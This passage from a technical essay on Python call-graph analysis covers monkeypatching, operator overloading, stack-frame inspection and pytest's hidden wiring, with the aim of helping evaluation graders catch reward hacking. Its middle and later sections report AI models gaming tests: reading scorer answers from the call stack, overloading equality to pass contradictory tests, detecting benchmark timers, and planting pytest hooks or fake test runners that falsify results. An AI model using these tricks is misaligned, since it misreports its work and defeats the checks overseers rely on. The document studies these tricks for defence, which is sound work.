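| Read a property | `window[id][propertyName]` | `getattr(obj, name)` |
| Call a function by name | `window[id](...)` | `globals()[name](...)` |

Using `ast.literal_eval()`, as in the first row, removes the problem because the function accepts only literal values such as numbers, strings and lists. The other rows replace arbitrary code with a lookup by name, so a tool still has to work out which names are possible. That is a much smaller problem, because a string passed to `getattr()` can select the wrong attribute but can't contain an import of its own.

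The study also traced where the strings came from. Of the 7,078 strings in the manual sessions, around 600 were constants and more than 3,000 were built by joining constants. Together these make up about half of the strings, but a static tool could not recover all of them, because some of the constants were in scripts that the page downloaded while running, as on google.com, and so would not have been in the program text at the start.

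Only 399 call sites, or 1.4 percent, received strings of more than one type, so a developer who logs the strings at one call site can usually guess what kind of replacement it needs. However, the next string could still be of a different type.

### Removing eval automatically

Richards and colleagues had hoped to show that other features could replace `eval`, but concluded that their data did not support this. Some programs needed `eval` to generate code, and between a quarter and two-fifths of the strings referred to local variables, which JavaScript can't look up by name. A follow-up paper, *Eval begone!*, however, argues that an algorithm could easily recognise the common patterns and that safer code could almost always replace them. It presents a semi-automated method for replacing them.

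In *Remedying the Eval that Men Do*, Jensen, Jonsson and Møller (2012) built the replacement into a data-flow analysis. When the analysis reaches a call to `eval` and has enough information about the string, it substitutes ordinary code with the same effect and continues. The analysis supplies the possible strings, and each replacement lets it follow the data further. If it can't get enough information about the string, the analysis fails.

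This method would suit Python's constant strings and narrow templates. Python also makes one kind of replacement easier, because a program can read a function's variables by name from the dictionary that `locals()` returns. Assigning to that dictionary does not change the variables, but an ordinary assignment inside `exec()` does not change them either.

The JavaScript percentages are a poor guide to Python programs. Websites in 2011 often used `eval` to read data because JavaScript had only recently gained a built-in function for this. They also used it to get around browser rules on fetching data from other sites. Usage also varies between languages. *What We Eval in the Shadows* (Goel, Donat-Bouillud and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 49 million calls to `eval` from 15,401 packages for the statistics language R, and found `eval` more pervasive there than the earlier work had reported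 for JavaScript. Richards and colleagues cite a Python study by Holkner and Harland, which found some uses of `eval` but covered too few programs to generalise from.

Searching only for calls to `eval` also gives an incomplete count. The JavaScript study found seven other ways to run text as code, which together were used far more often than `eval`. In Python, `timeit.timeit()` accepts the code to be timed as a string, and `typing.get_type_hints()` evaluates type annotations stored as text. A tool needs to treat the strings that such functions evaluate as code, even if `eval` and `exec` appear nowhere in the program.

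## Functions and operators replaced while the program runs

A program can change what a call in another file does without `exec()` or any string. After the assignment `time.time = simulated_clock` runs, any module in the process that calls `time.time()` calls `simulated_clock` instead. Such monkeypatching complicates static analysis because the assignment is in one file and the calls it redirects are in others, whose text stays the same.

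### Why an assignment in one file affects another

A Python module is an object with a dictionary that maps names to values. Because Python caches loaded modules, all files that import `time` normally share a single object. Assigning a new function to `time.time` changes an entry in that object's dictionary, so code in any of these files that later looks up `time.time` gets the new function.

Python uses the same dictionary when one function calls another. Like the code objects that `eval()` runs, a compiled function contains only the names of the functions it calls. On each call, Python looks for the name in the dictionary of the module that defines the calling function, and then among the built-ins. For example, `json.load()` reads a file and passes the text to `loads()`, another function in the same module. If a program assigns a new function to `json.loads`, `json.load()` uses it from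 the next call on. This would affect the test file in the example repository, although that file mentions only `json.load`.

An example in the documentation for *unittest.mock*, Python's standard tool for replacing objects in tests, relies on this lookup order to replace the built-in function `ord()`. The tool adds an entry `ord` to one module's dictionary, where Python finds it before it reaches the built-ins. In that module, `ord('c')` now returns 101 instead of 99, while other modules still use the original. Assigning to `builtins.ord` would change the result for all of them.

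Classes are mutable too. Assigning a function to `Shop.do_list` changes the method for every `Shop` object, including existing ones, because Python normally looks up methods in the class at each call. However, Python raises an error if a program tries to replace a method of a built-in type such as `int` or `list`.

Any Python code can make these assignments. Once pytest imports a submission, the submission can change the test file's module, pytest's own modules and any library they use.

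### A test that stops the clock

Suppose a shop has one module that checks whether a discount has expired and another that prints the time on receipts:

```python
# discounts.py
import time

def has_expired(deadline):
    return time.time() > deadline
```

```python
# receipts.py
from time import time

def stamp(text):
    return f"{int(time())} {text}"
```

`time.time()` returns the number of seconds since the start of 1970, currently about 1.8 billion. To test the first module at a known time, a programmer can replace the clock:

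```python
from unittest.mock import patch
from discounts import has_expired

def test_discount_still_valid():
    with patch("time.time", return_value=500):
        assert not has_expired(1000)
```

`patch()` splits the string `"time.time"` at the last dot, imports `time` and saves the original function. It then replaces the function with a mock, a stand-in object that here returns 500 when called. When the `with` block ends, `patch()` restores the original. The test's syntax tree contains the string but no assignment to `time.time`, so a static analysis tool detects the replacement only if it has a special rule for `patch()`.

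If the program loaded `receipts.py` before the test began, the patch has these effects inside the `with` block:

| Call | Changed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `time.time()` in `discounts.py` | Yes | Python looks up the function in the shared module at each call |
| `time.time()` in an installed library | Yes | The library uses the same module object |
| `time()` in `receipts.py` | No | The import gave `receipts.py` its own reference to the original |
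| `clock()`, after an earlier `clock = time.time` | No | The variable still refers to the original |
| `time.perf_counter()` | No | This is a different function |
| `datetime.now()` | No | Its compiled code doesn't look up `time.time` |

The call in `receipts.py` illustrates a common mistake, which Python's documentation discusses under "Where to patch". `from time import time` gives the function a second name in the dictionary of `receipts`, and replacing `time.time` does not affect that second name. A test of `stamp()` would have to patch `receipts.time` instead.

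The order of importing and patching also matters. If the program first imported `receipts.py` inside the `with` block, `receipts.time` would refer to the mock even after `patch()` restored `time.time`.

Pytest uses this behaviour by importing its own references to the timing functions, so a test that patches the `time` module doesn't distort the durations that pytest prints.

However, a separate reference doesn't help if the program changes the object itself. A file that runs `from shop import Shop` gets the same class as every other file that imports it, including any new method that another file assigns to the class. A program can also replace the body of a function written in Python by assigning to its `__code__` attribute. The autoreload feature of IPython, an interactive Python shell, does this so that existing references to a function run the latest version after the programmer edits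 the source. Python reports assignments to `__code__` to audit hooks, which are functions that the interpreter calls during certain operations.

### The edge from the grader to the submission

Suppose `conftest.py` in the example repository times each test by calling `time.time()` before and after it. `solution.py` replaces `time.time` with a simulated clock so that it can simulate a day of orders without waiting a day, but the programmer forgot to restore the original. `conftest.py` will then record simulated durations.

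The grader, `conftest.py`, and the submission, `solution.py`, don't refer to each other. In the import graph, both have an edge to `time`, but there is no path from one to the other. But when `conftest.py` calls `time.time()`, a function in `solution.py` runs, so the call graph should contain an edge from the grader to the submission.

A tool that starts at `solution.py` and follows its imports and calls will not find this edge. To find it, the tool has to record that `solution.py` assigns to `time.time`, then search for all code that reads this attribute. The search must cover the grader files, pytest and the libraries they call, because the affected call may be several levels down, as with `json.load()` and `loads()`.

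The same thing can happen outside Python. Houlamy and colleagues describe an agent that replaced a download program on its machine. The test setup later ran this program, which installed a modified test runner that reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task. A tool that analyses only Python code has no node for the download program, so it can't connect the replacement to the later test run.

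### Comparisons that run submitted code

A submission can also have the grader run its code without replacing anything. The example test ends with `assert total(case["order"]) == case["answer"]`, and the comparison looks like this in the syntax tree, slightly abridged:

```
Compare(left=Call(func=Name(id='total')), ops=[Eq()], comparators=[...])
```

The tree contains one call, to `total`. But `==` is also a call, because Python lets each class define its own comparison method. A shop might have a class for amounts of money:

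```python
class Money:
    def __init__(self, amount):
        self.amount = amount

    def __eq__(self, other):
        return round(self.amount, 2) == round(float(other), 2)
```

If `total()` returns a `Money` object, the test runs this `__eq__` method, and a total of 10.001 passes when the expected answer is 10. Rounding to the nearest cent may be reasonable, but the submitted code now sets the tolerance used to check its own answer.

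Python evaluates `a == b` in these steps:

1. Python normally calls the `__eq__` method of `a`'s class. If `b`'s class is a subclass of `a`'s class, Python tries `b`'s method first.
2. If this method returns the special value `NotImplemented`, Python calls the other object's method with the operands swapped.
3. If both methods return `NotImplemented`, Python checks whether `a` and `b` are the same object.

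Putting the expected answer on the left of `==` doesn't keep submitted code out of the comparison. An integer's `__eq__` method returns `NotImplemented` when it receives a `Money` object, so Python then calls `Money`'s own `__eq__` method.

Checking that the result is a list doesn't help either, because comparing two lists compares their elements. The mock library has an object, `ANY`, that compares equal to everything, for tests in which some value doesn't matter. In one of Python's examples, a test compares the words of `'hello world'` with `['hello', ANY]` and passes. A program can also set up such a comparison while it runs, by setting the return value of a mock's `__eq__` method to `True`.

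Other operations call methods in the same way. Sorting uses `<`, a `for` loop gets an iterator from an object, and a `with` statement calls one method at the start of the block and another at the end. A tool that looks only for call expressions misses all of these edges. In a project with 500 `==` comparisons and 40 `__eq__` methods, linking every comparison to every method would produce 20,000 edges, most of them false. A more precise tool has to work out which classes the operands can belong to and account for `__eq__` methods that don't appear in the source code, such as those that `dataclasses` generates.

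Hu and colleagues list three known ways to make pytest pass an incorrect solution, one of which is to use objects that always compare equal. Their stricter evaluator runs the solution in a separate process and compares the returned and expected values as strings, so it never calls the object's `__eq__` method. Converting the object to a string can still run submitted code, but that code would have to produce the right answer to pass.

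### Models that replaced functions and operators

METR's June 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* gave early figures for how often models cheat in evaluations. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of OpenAI o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Reward hacking was over 43 times more common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, occurring in about 30 percent of runs. These rates include only the cases METR detected.

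Besides the model that replaced its evaluator with a stub, METR describes one that overrode the equality test used to check its answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites another METR example, in which a model replaced the time function to mislead the scoring code. The simulated clock did the same to `conftest.py`, though it was not meant to mislead.

Telling models not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a table from METR's post that gives the rate of reward hacking as 80 percent with the original prompt, 70 percent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

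*ImpossibleBench* gives more detail on operators. Zhong and colleagues took 349 real programming tasks from SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions, so a solution could pass only by cheating or otherwise violating the description. In one version, the tests also contradicted each other. GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the tasks in that version, although it was told to stop and report any flawed tests.

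GPT-5 and o3 overloaded comparison operators in more than 14 percent of the cheating runs on this version, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files. These shares are approximate because Claude Opus 4 sorted the runs into categories.

Some of the solutions would be hard to follow even for a tool with the right call graph. In one task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that compared equal to any string. In another, two fields had to be unequal at first and equal after an ordering comparison, so o3 wrote a `<` method that set a flag to change the result of later `==` comparisons. GPT-4.1 wrote a method that changed an object's class when the test read a particular attribute.

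These solutions changed only the project's own code, so protecting the test files would not have stopped them. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, models could no longer pass by editing them but could still overload operators. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to close to zero but also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks.

Reports on newer models show that cheating has continued, though they contain less about replaced functions. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its examples involve extracting information about hidden tests and expected answers. The cheating also made it hard to measure the model's abilities, which METR does by estimating the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about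 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

Rogero also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs from their behaviour. *ImpossibleBench* found that more capable models generally cheat more, with the Claude models as an exception, while *SpecBench* found the opposite. These findings cover all kinds of cheating, so they don't show how much of it depends on replaced functions or operators.

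### Aliases and the order of assignments

To find replaced functions, a tool has to keep track of what each attribute of a module or class can hold. This is easy for `time.time = simulated_clock`, but a program can also reach the module under another name:

```python
import time

def freeze(module, value):
    module.time = lambda: value

clock = time
freeze(clock, 500)
```

The function `freeze()` changes `time.time`, but its code doesn't identify the module it changes. A tool has to follow the module object from `time` to `clock` and into the parameter `module`, much as PyCG follows functions passed as arguments. The program could also get the module from `sys.modules` or change its dictionary through `vars(time)`. If the program uses `setattr(module, name, value)`, the tool also needs the possible values of `name`. Without them, it may have to treat a large part of the call graph as uncertain.

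The tool must also track when each assignment happens. A flow-sensitive analysis records what `time.time` holds at each point in the program. A flow-insensitive analysis keeps one set of possible values for the whole program, which is simpler and faster. In the clock test, this set contains the real function and the mock, so the tool links every `time.time()` call to both.

A flow-insensitive tool includes the edges to both the original function and its replacement, but it can also add many false ones. Suppose a project calls `time.time()` in 30 places and has ten tests, each of which installs its own fake clock. The tool gives each call 11 possible targets, for a total of 330 edges. If each fake clock is in place for only two of the calls, at most 30 edges to the original function and 20 to the fakes are real, so the precision is at most 50/330, or about 15 percent.

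A flow-insensitive tool also can't distinguish a test that restores the clock from a submission that leaves it changed, as a grader needs to. And it can't determine whether `receipts.py` imported the function before or after the replacement, so it may report that a call has changed when it still uses the original function.

Flow-sensitive analysis can separate these cases, but the order of assignments is often hard to work out. A module's top-level code runs when some file first imports it, so the order can depend on which test file pytest loads first. A `with` block marks where a patch begins and ends, but a program can also begin a patch with `start()` in one function and end it with `stop()` in another. When `patch()` decorates a class, it applies to every method whose name begins with `test`, so the patch doesn't appear in the methods' own code.

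Even if the order is clear, a tool can discard the old value only when it can determine exactly which object the assignment changes. If `freeze()` might receive either of two modules, the tool has to treat both the old function and the new one as possible in each module.

Finding a replacement in the source code also doesn't show that it affected the grade. Hu and colleagues note that the code their static detector finds may never run or may have no effect, and that the solution might have passed without it. They therefore label a submission a reward hack only if the detector finds one of the three known methods and the submission passes the ordinary pytest evaluation but fails the stricter one.

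## Stack inspection and the hidden wiring of test frameworks

A Python function can find out which function called it and read that function's variables. Its code doesn't have to refer to the caller at all, whereas a submission that replaces `time.time` needs an assignment that a tool can look for. Test frameworks also create connections that are missing from the text, such as pytest's calls to test functions, which don't appear in the test files because pytest chooses by name which functions to run and which arguments to pass them.

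### What a frame holds

Each call to a Python function has its own frame. Python's *Frame objects* and Python's *inspect* list the contents, which include:

| Attribute | Contents |
|---|---|
| `f_code` | The code object that the call is running, with the function's name and file |
| `f_locals` | The call's local variables |
| `f_globals` | The dictionary of the module that defines the function |
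| `f_lineno` | The current line number |
| `f_back` | The caller's frame |

A program can walk up the call stack by following `f_back` from frame to frame until it reaches the outermost one, which has no caller.

`sys._getframe(0)` returns the current function's frame, and `sys._getframe(1)` returns its caller's. According to Python's *r74781* (2009), a change to the documentation, the function is for internal and specialized purposes only, and some implementations of Python may not support frames. A small debugging helper shows how it works:

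```python
import sys

def show(name):
    caller = sys._getframe(1)
    print(f"line {caller.f_lineno}: {name} = {caller.f_locals[name]}")

def checkout(items):
    subtotal = sum(items)
    show("subtotal")
    return subtotal
```

`checkout([5, 10])` prints a line number and `subtotal = 15`. It passes only the string `"subtotal"` to `show()`, which reads the value 15 from the caller's frame.

A Python frame usually disappears when its call ends, but it can outlive the call. An exception's traceback, for example, links to the frames that the exception passed through, along with their variables. Some web frameworks use these frames to show developers the variables' values at the moment of failure.

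### Warnings, named tuples and debuggers

Much ordinary code depends on frames. Suppose a program calls an outdated library function that prints a warning. The line that needs fixing is in the program, so the warning should point there. The library can arrange this by passing `stacklevel=2` to `warnings.warn()`. Since Python 3.12, according to Python's *warnings*, a library can also have `warn()` skip every frame from its own directory.

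The caller can also determine what the warning does. By default, Python shows a `DeprecationWarning` only if code in the main program triggers it, and a developer can turn warnings from one module into exceptions. The same library function may therefore print a message, do nothing visible or raise an error, depending on which module calls it.

`namedtuple()` looks up its caller too. It records the calling module's name in the new class so that Python can find the class when it loads saved objects.

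Debuggers need to change variables as well as read them. Before Python 3.13, changing variables inside functions was unreliable because `f_locals` was a dictionary copied from the real variables, and changes to the copy could get lost. *PEP 667* (Shannon and Gao, 2021) proposed replacing the copy with a direct view of the variables, and Python 3.13 adopted this. In one of the PEP's examples, a function sets `x` to 1, changes it to 2 through its own frame's `f_locals` and then prints it. The function prints 1 in Python 3.12 and 2 in Python 3.13.

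This also weakens an assumption that static tools rely on:

```python
def price_of(quantity):
    rate = 2
    log("calculating price")
    return rate * quantity
```

Constant propagation would replace `rate` with 2 in the last line, because nothing in `price_of()` changes it in between. But in Python 3.13, `log()` can change `rate` through the caller's frame. It can't delete the variable, and any new name it adds to the frame doesn't become an ordinary local variable.

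The same change lets code run by `exec()` reassign a function's variables if the program passes `exec()` the `f_locals` of that function's frame instead of relying on the default copy.

### Reading the caller's variables during a test

While `total()` runs in the example repository, its caller's frame holds `cases`, which contains all the expected answers, and `case`, which contains the expected answer for the current order.

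Taint tracking from `expected.json` would show the answers going only into the comparison, which is correct for a normal solution. But if `total()` reads its caller's frame, the answers can also reach its return value. The submission might import `sys`, but it doesn't need to open a file, import the test or accept an extra parameter. It also doesn't need to contain the name `cases`, since code can search a frame for values by type.

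The frame also exposes the test module's dictionary as `f_globals`, so `total()` could replace a function in that module without importing the module.

To model `sys._getframe(1)` soundly, a tool has to treat the local variables of every possible caller as inputs to the function that contains the call. If 30 functions call `show()` and each has six local variables, there are 180 possible flows. The tool can discard most of them if it can determine that the argument is always `"subtotal"`. But if the code follows `f_back` to the top of the stack, the tool also has to include the callers' callers, which in a test run include pytest's own functions.

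The caller can differ from the function that appears to make the call in the source code. A generator, which produces values one at a time, can be created in one function and resumed in another, and its frame's `f_back` then points to the frame of the function that resumed it.

Code can also reach such data without inspecting frames. `gc.get_objects()`, which helps developers find memory leaks, returns the container objects that Python's garbage collector tracks. During the test, these would include the list `cases`.

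If the submission runs in a separate process, neither method can reach the test's frames and objects, but the submission may still be able to open the answer file. Houlamy and colleagues therefore keep the expected answers outside the environment where the submitted code runs.

### Two cases from AI evaluations

In the call-stack case that METR reported, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a function that runs on a graphics processor. The scorer compared the kernel's output with a known correct answer. o3's code searched the call stack, found the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned it, so the scorer compared the correct answer with itself.

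According to o3's comment in the code, the function ran a real kernel if it could not find the answer, so someone who tried it outside the scorer might have seen it work as intended. The code also disabled a synchronization step that the scorer needed to measure execution time, so it both inspected the stack and changed how shared code behaved.

In this case, static analysis misses that the submission's return value depends on a value in the scorer's frames. If the scorer had computed the correct answer after calling o3's function, the answer would not yet have been in those frames. But the function could still have used them to reach the scorer's globals, including any reference function stored there.

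A program can also inspect the stack just to recognise its caller. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 498 tasks to speed up popular Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas. In each task, the agent had to make a slow piece of code, the workload, run faster without breaking the library's tests. Its score depended on its speedup relative to a human expert's.

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found that some model-written patches made the library faster only when they detected that they were being timed. The patches checked whether Python's `timeit` module was running them or whether a calling function was named `workload`, the name the benchmark uses. If so, they could skip work or reuse stored results.

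These patches used the caller's identity to determine which branch of the code ran. They did not need to take any answers from the benchmark. A call graph that includes both branches would contain every call the patch could make, but it would not show that the choice of branch depended on the timer. The library's correctness tests might also miss the problem, because both branches could return the same result.

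Ma and colleagues argue that an optimization should never need information about its caller, although it may reasonably depend on the size or type of its input. Their expert patches support this, since only one used stack frames, and it sped up `find_stack_level()`, a pandas function that exists to inspect the stack. The benchmark now rejects patches that add stack inspection. The rule is sensible for performance patches but would be too strict for code in general, because printing a useful warning can require the caller's location.

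### How pytest connects tests to other code

To show pytest's implicit connections, it helps to reorganise the example slightly. Suppose the programmer moves the code that loads the expected answers into `conftest.py`, where other tests can use it too, and adds the timer mentioned earlier:

```python
# tests/conftest.py
import json
import time
import pytest

@pytest.fixture
def cases():
    with open("tests/expected.json") as f:
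        return json.load(f)

@pytest.fixture(autouse=True)
def timer():
    start = time.time()
    yield
    print("seconds:", time.time() - start)
```

```python
# tests/test_total.py
from solution import total

def test_total(cases):
    for case in cases:
        assert total(case["order"]) == case["answer"]
```

Nothing in this code calls `test_total`, `cases` or `timer`, and nothing imports `conftest.py`. Pytest makes these connections as follows.

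To collect tests, pytest searches for files whose names match `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`. It imports them and collects functions whose names begin with `test`, including methods in classes whose names begin with `Test`. A project can change these patterns in its settings. Pytest examines each module after importing it, so it also collects matching functions that the module imported from elsewhere. If `solution.py` had a function called `test_discount` and the test file imported it, pytest would run it as a test.

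Collection can also change which file an import finds. By default, pytest puts a test file's directory at the front of `sys.path` if the directory has no `__init__.py`. In the example, that directory is `tests/`, but `solution.py` is one level higher. Running `python -m pytest` from the top directory adds that directory to the path, so the import works. With plain `pytest`, the import fails unless a setting or an installed package makes `solution` available.

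Because `test_total` has a parameter called `cases`, pytest looks for a fixture function with that name, calls it and passes in the result. It looks first in the test's class and file, then in `conftest.py` files from the test's directory upwards, and finally in plugins. The `timer` fixture is declared with `autouse=True`, so it runs for every test under `tests/` even though no test mentions it. Its code before `yield` runs before the test, and the rest runs afterwards.

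Pytest loads each `conftest.py` that applies to the tests it runs. A `conftest.py` in the top directory applies to tests in all the directories below it, so a submission can affect the tests without changing anything under `tests/`.

**Hooks.** Pytest also calls functions with certain names at fixed points in the test run. These hooks can be in `conftest.py` or in a plugin. For example, this hook moves slow tests to the end:

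```python
def pytest_collection_modifyitems(items):
    items.sort(key=lambda item: "slow" in item.keywords)
```

The function changes the list in place and could also remove tests from it. Other hooks can change the reported results. Houlamy and colleagues describe an attack on SWE-bench in which a patch adds a `conftest.py` file with a hook that overwrites the reported outcome of each test, so the report can be false even when the tests are correct and unchanged. Running the tests in a fresh container doesn't necessarily help, because some benchmarks first apply the agent's patch there, including any files it adds.

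Pytest also loads plugins automatically by reading the metadata of installed Python packages, so a plugin can provide fixtures and hooks to a project whose files never mention it.

**Rewritten assertions.** Pytest adds an import hook that changes the `assert` statements in test files, so that a failed test can show the values involved. It parses the file, edits the syntax tree and compiles the result. The assertion in the example then works roughly like this, where `explain()` stands for pytest's code for building an error message:

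```python
result = total(case["order"])
answer = case["answer"]
if not result == answer:
    raise AssertionError(explain(result, answer))
```

If the comparison fails, pytest converts the values to text, which can run a `__repr__` method from the submission even though the original source code contains no call to it.

Rewriting also changes what a frame contains. Suppose a test has the line `assert reference(order) == total(order)`. Without rewriting, Python keeps the result of `reference(order)` on an internal stack that `f_locals` doesn't include. Pytest's version stores it in a local variable with a generated name, so `total()` can read it from the caller's frame. A tool that analyses only the original file would not detect this variable.

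While a test runs, pytest sets the environment variable `PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST` to a value such as `tests/test_total.py::test_total (call)`, which helps developers find out which test has stalled. Any code in the process can read the variable, and so can programs that the test starts. A submission could use it to recognise a particular test without inspecting the stack.

### The same repository drawn twice

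A tool that knows nothing about pytest finds these edges in the two test files, leaving out imports of libraries:

```
tests/test_total.py
    imports ------> solution.py
    test_total
        calls ----> total

tests/conftest.py
    cases
        reads ----> tests/expected.json
    timer
        calls ----> time.time
```

The graph has two separate parts. The test and the submission are in one, and the expected answers are in the other. When pytest runs the test, they form a single graph:

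```
pytest
    loads --------> tests/conftest.py       (by file name)
    loads --------> tests/test_total.py     (by file name)
                        imports --> solution.py
    calls --------> timer                   (autouse)
                        calls ----> time.time
    calls --------> cases                   (by parameter name)
                        reads ----> tests/expected.json
    calls --------> test_total              (by function name)
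                        receives -> the result of cases
                        calls ----> total

can read the frames of

test_total and pytest
```

The edge from `cases` to `test_total` matters most for tracking the answers. The first drawing lacks this edge, so `cases` in the test file is a parameter with an unknown value, and a taint analysis that starts from `expected.json` stops at the fixture's return value.

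### Adding pytest's rules to a static tool

Most of these edges follow fixed rules, so a tool that models pytest can add them. Pants, for example, can infer that a test depends on the `conftest.py` files in its own directory and the directories above it.

| Connection | How a tool can add it | When this isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Pytest to a test function | Apply the name patterns from the project's settings | A hook changes the list of tests, or code creates tests while running |
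| Test to fixture | Match parameter names in pytest's search order | Code requests a fixture by a name it computes |
| Pytest to `conftest.py` | Check the test's directory and its parents | A command-line option turns off loading |
| Pytest to an installed plugin | Read the installed packages' metadata | The tests run on a machine with different packages |
| Failed assertion to `__repr__` | Link to the method of each class the values may have | The tool can't determine the classes |
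| Function to its caller's variables | Treat the variables of all possible callers as inputs | The function searches the whole stack |

The model has to follow the rules closely to be precise. Suppose a project has five directories, each with its own fixture called `client`, and 60 tests that each use one of them. A tool that matches only names links every test to all five fixtures and reports 300 edges. Only 60 are real, so its precision is 20 percent. If the tool also follows pytest's search order, it reports only the 60 real edges.

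Even a perfect model of pytest can't predict what every hook will do, because hooks are ordinary Python functions. A hook might read an environment variable and remove half of the tests. A tool can report that the hook receives the list of tests and may change it, but may not be able to determine which tests will run. Similarly, a tool can't determine which fixture `request.getfixturevalue(name)` will fetch unless it can work out the possible values of `name`, as with `getattr()`.

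A cautious tool could link such a hook to every test and such a request to every available fixture. A grader may find it more useful to know whether a submission includes a `conftest.py` or a pytest hook, since many tasks give the agent no reason to add one. Someone could then review the file by hand. This check would not work for a task that asks the agent to improve the test suite.

Ma and colleagues combined static and dynamic analysis to find which tests exercised the code that each expert patch changed. They ran each library's tests under coverage.py, a tool that records which lines of a program run. This catches calls that go through fixtures and hooks without needing a model of pytest. Importing a file also runs the lines that define its functions, which produces some misleading matches, so they used the syntax tree to filter these out. They then added a static analysis that follows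 references between names. The average task had about 54,000 relevant tests, and the largest had 222,000.

A record of executed lines still doesn't show where a function got its data. For o3's kernel, such a record could have shown that the code searching the stack ran, but not that the value this code returned came from the scorer.

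## What Python call-graph tools recover and what they miss

Most Python programs never search the call stack or replace another module's functions, but call-graph tools still miss many of their calls, often because the program stores a function or class in a variable and calls it somewhere else. PyCG, JARVIS and PoTo each track these values differently. Studies that ran real programs and recorded their calls give the best estimate of how many calls these tools miss.

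### PyCG's assignment graph

This ten-line module, `report.py`, exports rows in two formats:

```python
def to_csv(rows): return ",".join(rows)
def to_text(rows): return "\n".join(rows)
def export(rows, writer):
    return writer(rows)
def pick():
    return to_text
default = to_csv
chosen = pick()
export(["a", "b"], default)
export(["c", "d"], chosen)
```

`export()` calls `to_csv()` the first time it runs and `to_text()` the second, although its body contains neither name. PyCG finds both calls by building what Salis and colleagues call an assignment graph. Its nodes are the program's functions, classes, modules and variables, and each arrow leads from a variable to something it may hold.

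PyCG identifies a variable by its name and the place that defines it, so `export.writer` is the parameter `writer` of `export()`. It also adds a variable called `ret` to each function to stand for the return value. For this module, it adds these arrows (leaving out the ones for `rows`):

| Code | Arrow |
|---|---|
| `return to_text` | `pick.ret` → `to_text` |
| `default = to_csv` | `default` → `to_csv` |
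| `chosen = pick()` | `chosen` → `pick.ret` |
| `export(["a", "b"], default)` | `export.writer` → `default` |
| `export(["c", "d"], chosen)` | `export.writer` → `chosen` |

On its first pass, PyCG reaches `writer(rows)` before it has processed any call to `export()`, so it has not yet recorded what `writer` may hold. On the second pass, it follows the arrows from `export.writer` to `to_csv` and `to_text`. It then connects the `rows` parameters of these functions to the one in `export()`, and their return values to `export.ret`. A third pass adds nothing, so PyCG stops. It always stops eventually, because a program has finitely many functions and variables to connect.

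PyCG then goes through the calls once more to build the call graph. At `writer(rows)`, it starts from `export.writer` and follows every path. One path leads through `default` to `to_csv`, and the other leads through `chosen` and `pick.ret` to `to_text`. The result is

```
report.py (top level) ---> pick
report.py (top level) ---> export
export ------------------> to_csv
export ------------------> to_text
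```

PyCG misses the two calls to `join()`. It doesn't record which values are strings, lists or other built-in types, so it can't resolve calls to their methods.

The analysis is also context-insensitive, meaning that it combines all calls to `export()` in the graph. If one function always passed it `to_csv` and another always passed it `to_text`, the graph would still contain a path from each function to both writers.

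If the classes `Csv` and `Text` both have a `write()` method, PyCG treats them as separate methods, whereas some JavaScript tools treat all attributes called `write` as one. For an inherited method, PyCG searches the parent classes in the same order as Python.

### Comparison with call graphs made by hand

Salis and colleagues first tested PyCG on 112 tiny programs, each demonstrating one language feature. PyCG reported no false edges in 111 of them and found every edge in 103.

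For a more realistic test, they chose five popular packages with fewer than 3,500 lines each. One of the researchers read the code and wrote down the call graph by hand, which took about ten hours per package. They compared these graphs with the output of PyCG and two older tools:

| Tool | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| PyCG | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| Pyan | 74.4% | 20.6% |
| Depends | 98.7% | 14.4% |

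Pyan crashed on two of the five packages, so its averages cover only the other three. PyCG's recall ranged from 61.6 percent for Sublist3r, a program that looks for a website's subdomains, to 89.7 percent for a face-recognition package.

People also miss calls when they read code. Salis and colleagues checked the hand-made call graphs against the tools' output and found 90 missing edges out of 2,506. This check could reveal only calls that at least one tool had found.

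### JARVIS and the order of assignments

Unlike PyCG, JARVIS is flow-sensitive. JARVIS keeps a separate graph for each function and updates it after every expression. At an `if`, it copies the graph for each branch and merges the copies where the branches meet. Outside loops, a new assignment replaces the old value instead of adding to it.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between PyCG and JARVIS with code from bpytop, a program that displays processor and memory use. The function `process()` stores the class `Cpu` in a shared attribute, calls `redo()` on whatever the attribute holds, and later stores `Mem` there. Another function stores `Proc` in the same attribute. PyCG links `process()` to the `redo()` methods of all three classes. JARVIS determines that the attribute can only hold `Cpu` at the time of the call, so it reports only the correct edge, to `Cpu.redo()`.

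JARVIS also analyses code on demand. PyCG analyses every function in the files it receives, while JARVIS starts from functions the user chooses and analyses another function only when it finds a call to it. If JARVIS reaches a function again with the same argument types, it reuses the earlier result.

This saves a lot of time when the analysis includes libraries. Huang and colleagues tested six applications of 500 to 5,000 lines. Each used about 200 libraries, which brought the total to between 108,000 and 515,000 lines per application. When they adapted PyCG to analyse all of this code, it ran for more than 24 hours on four applications and crashed on the other two. JARVIS, starting from the application's functions, took eight seconds on average.

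To measure accuracy, the researchers recorded the calls made during test runs, then read the applications' functions to add calls the tests had not triggered. This took six person-months and produced a list of about 20,000 calls.

| Code analysed | PyCG precision | PyCG recall | JARVIS precision | JARVIS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions in the application | 99% | 76% | 99% | 82% |
| Application functions reachable from the starting functions | 100% | 61% | 100% | 66% |
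| The same, with libraries | 19% | 48% | 35% | 60% |

PyCG's figures in the last row are for a single pass, because it ran out of memory on two applications during the second.

The last two rows use a stricter measure. Huang and colleagues compared whole chains of calls from the starting functions instead of checking each call separately, so one false call makes all the later calls on its chain count as false. They attribute the lower recall in these rows mainly to the stricter measure.

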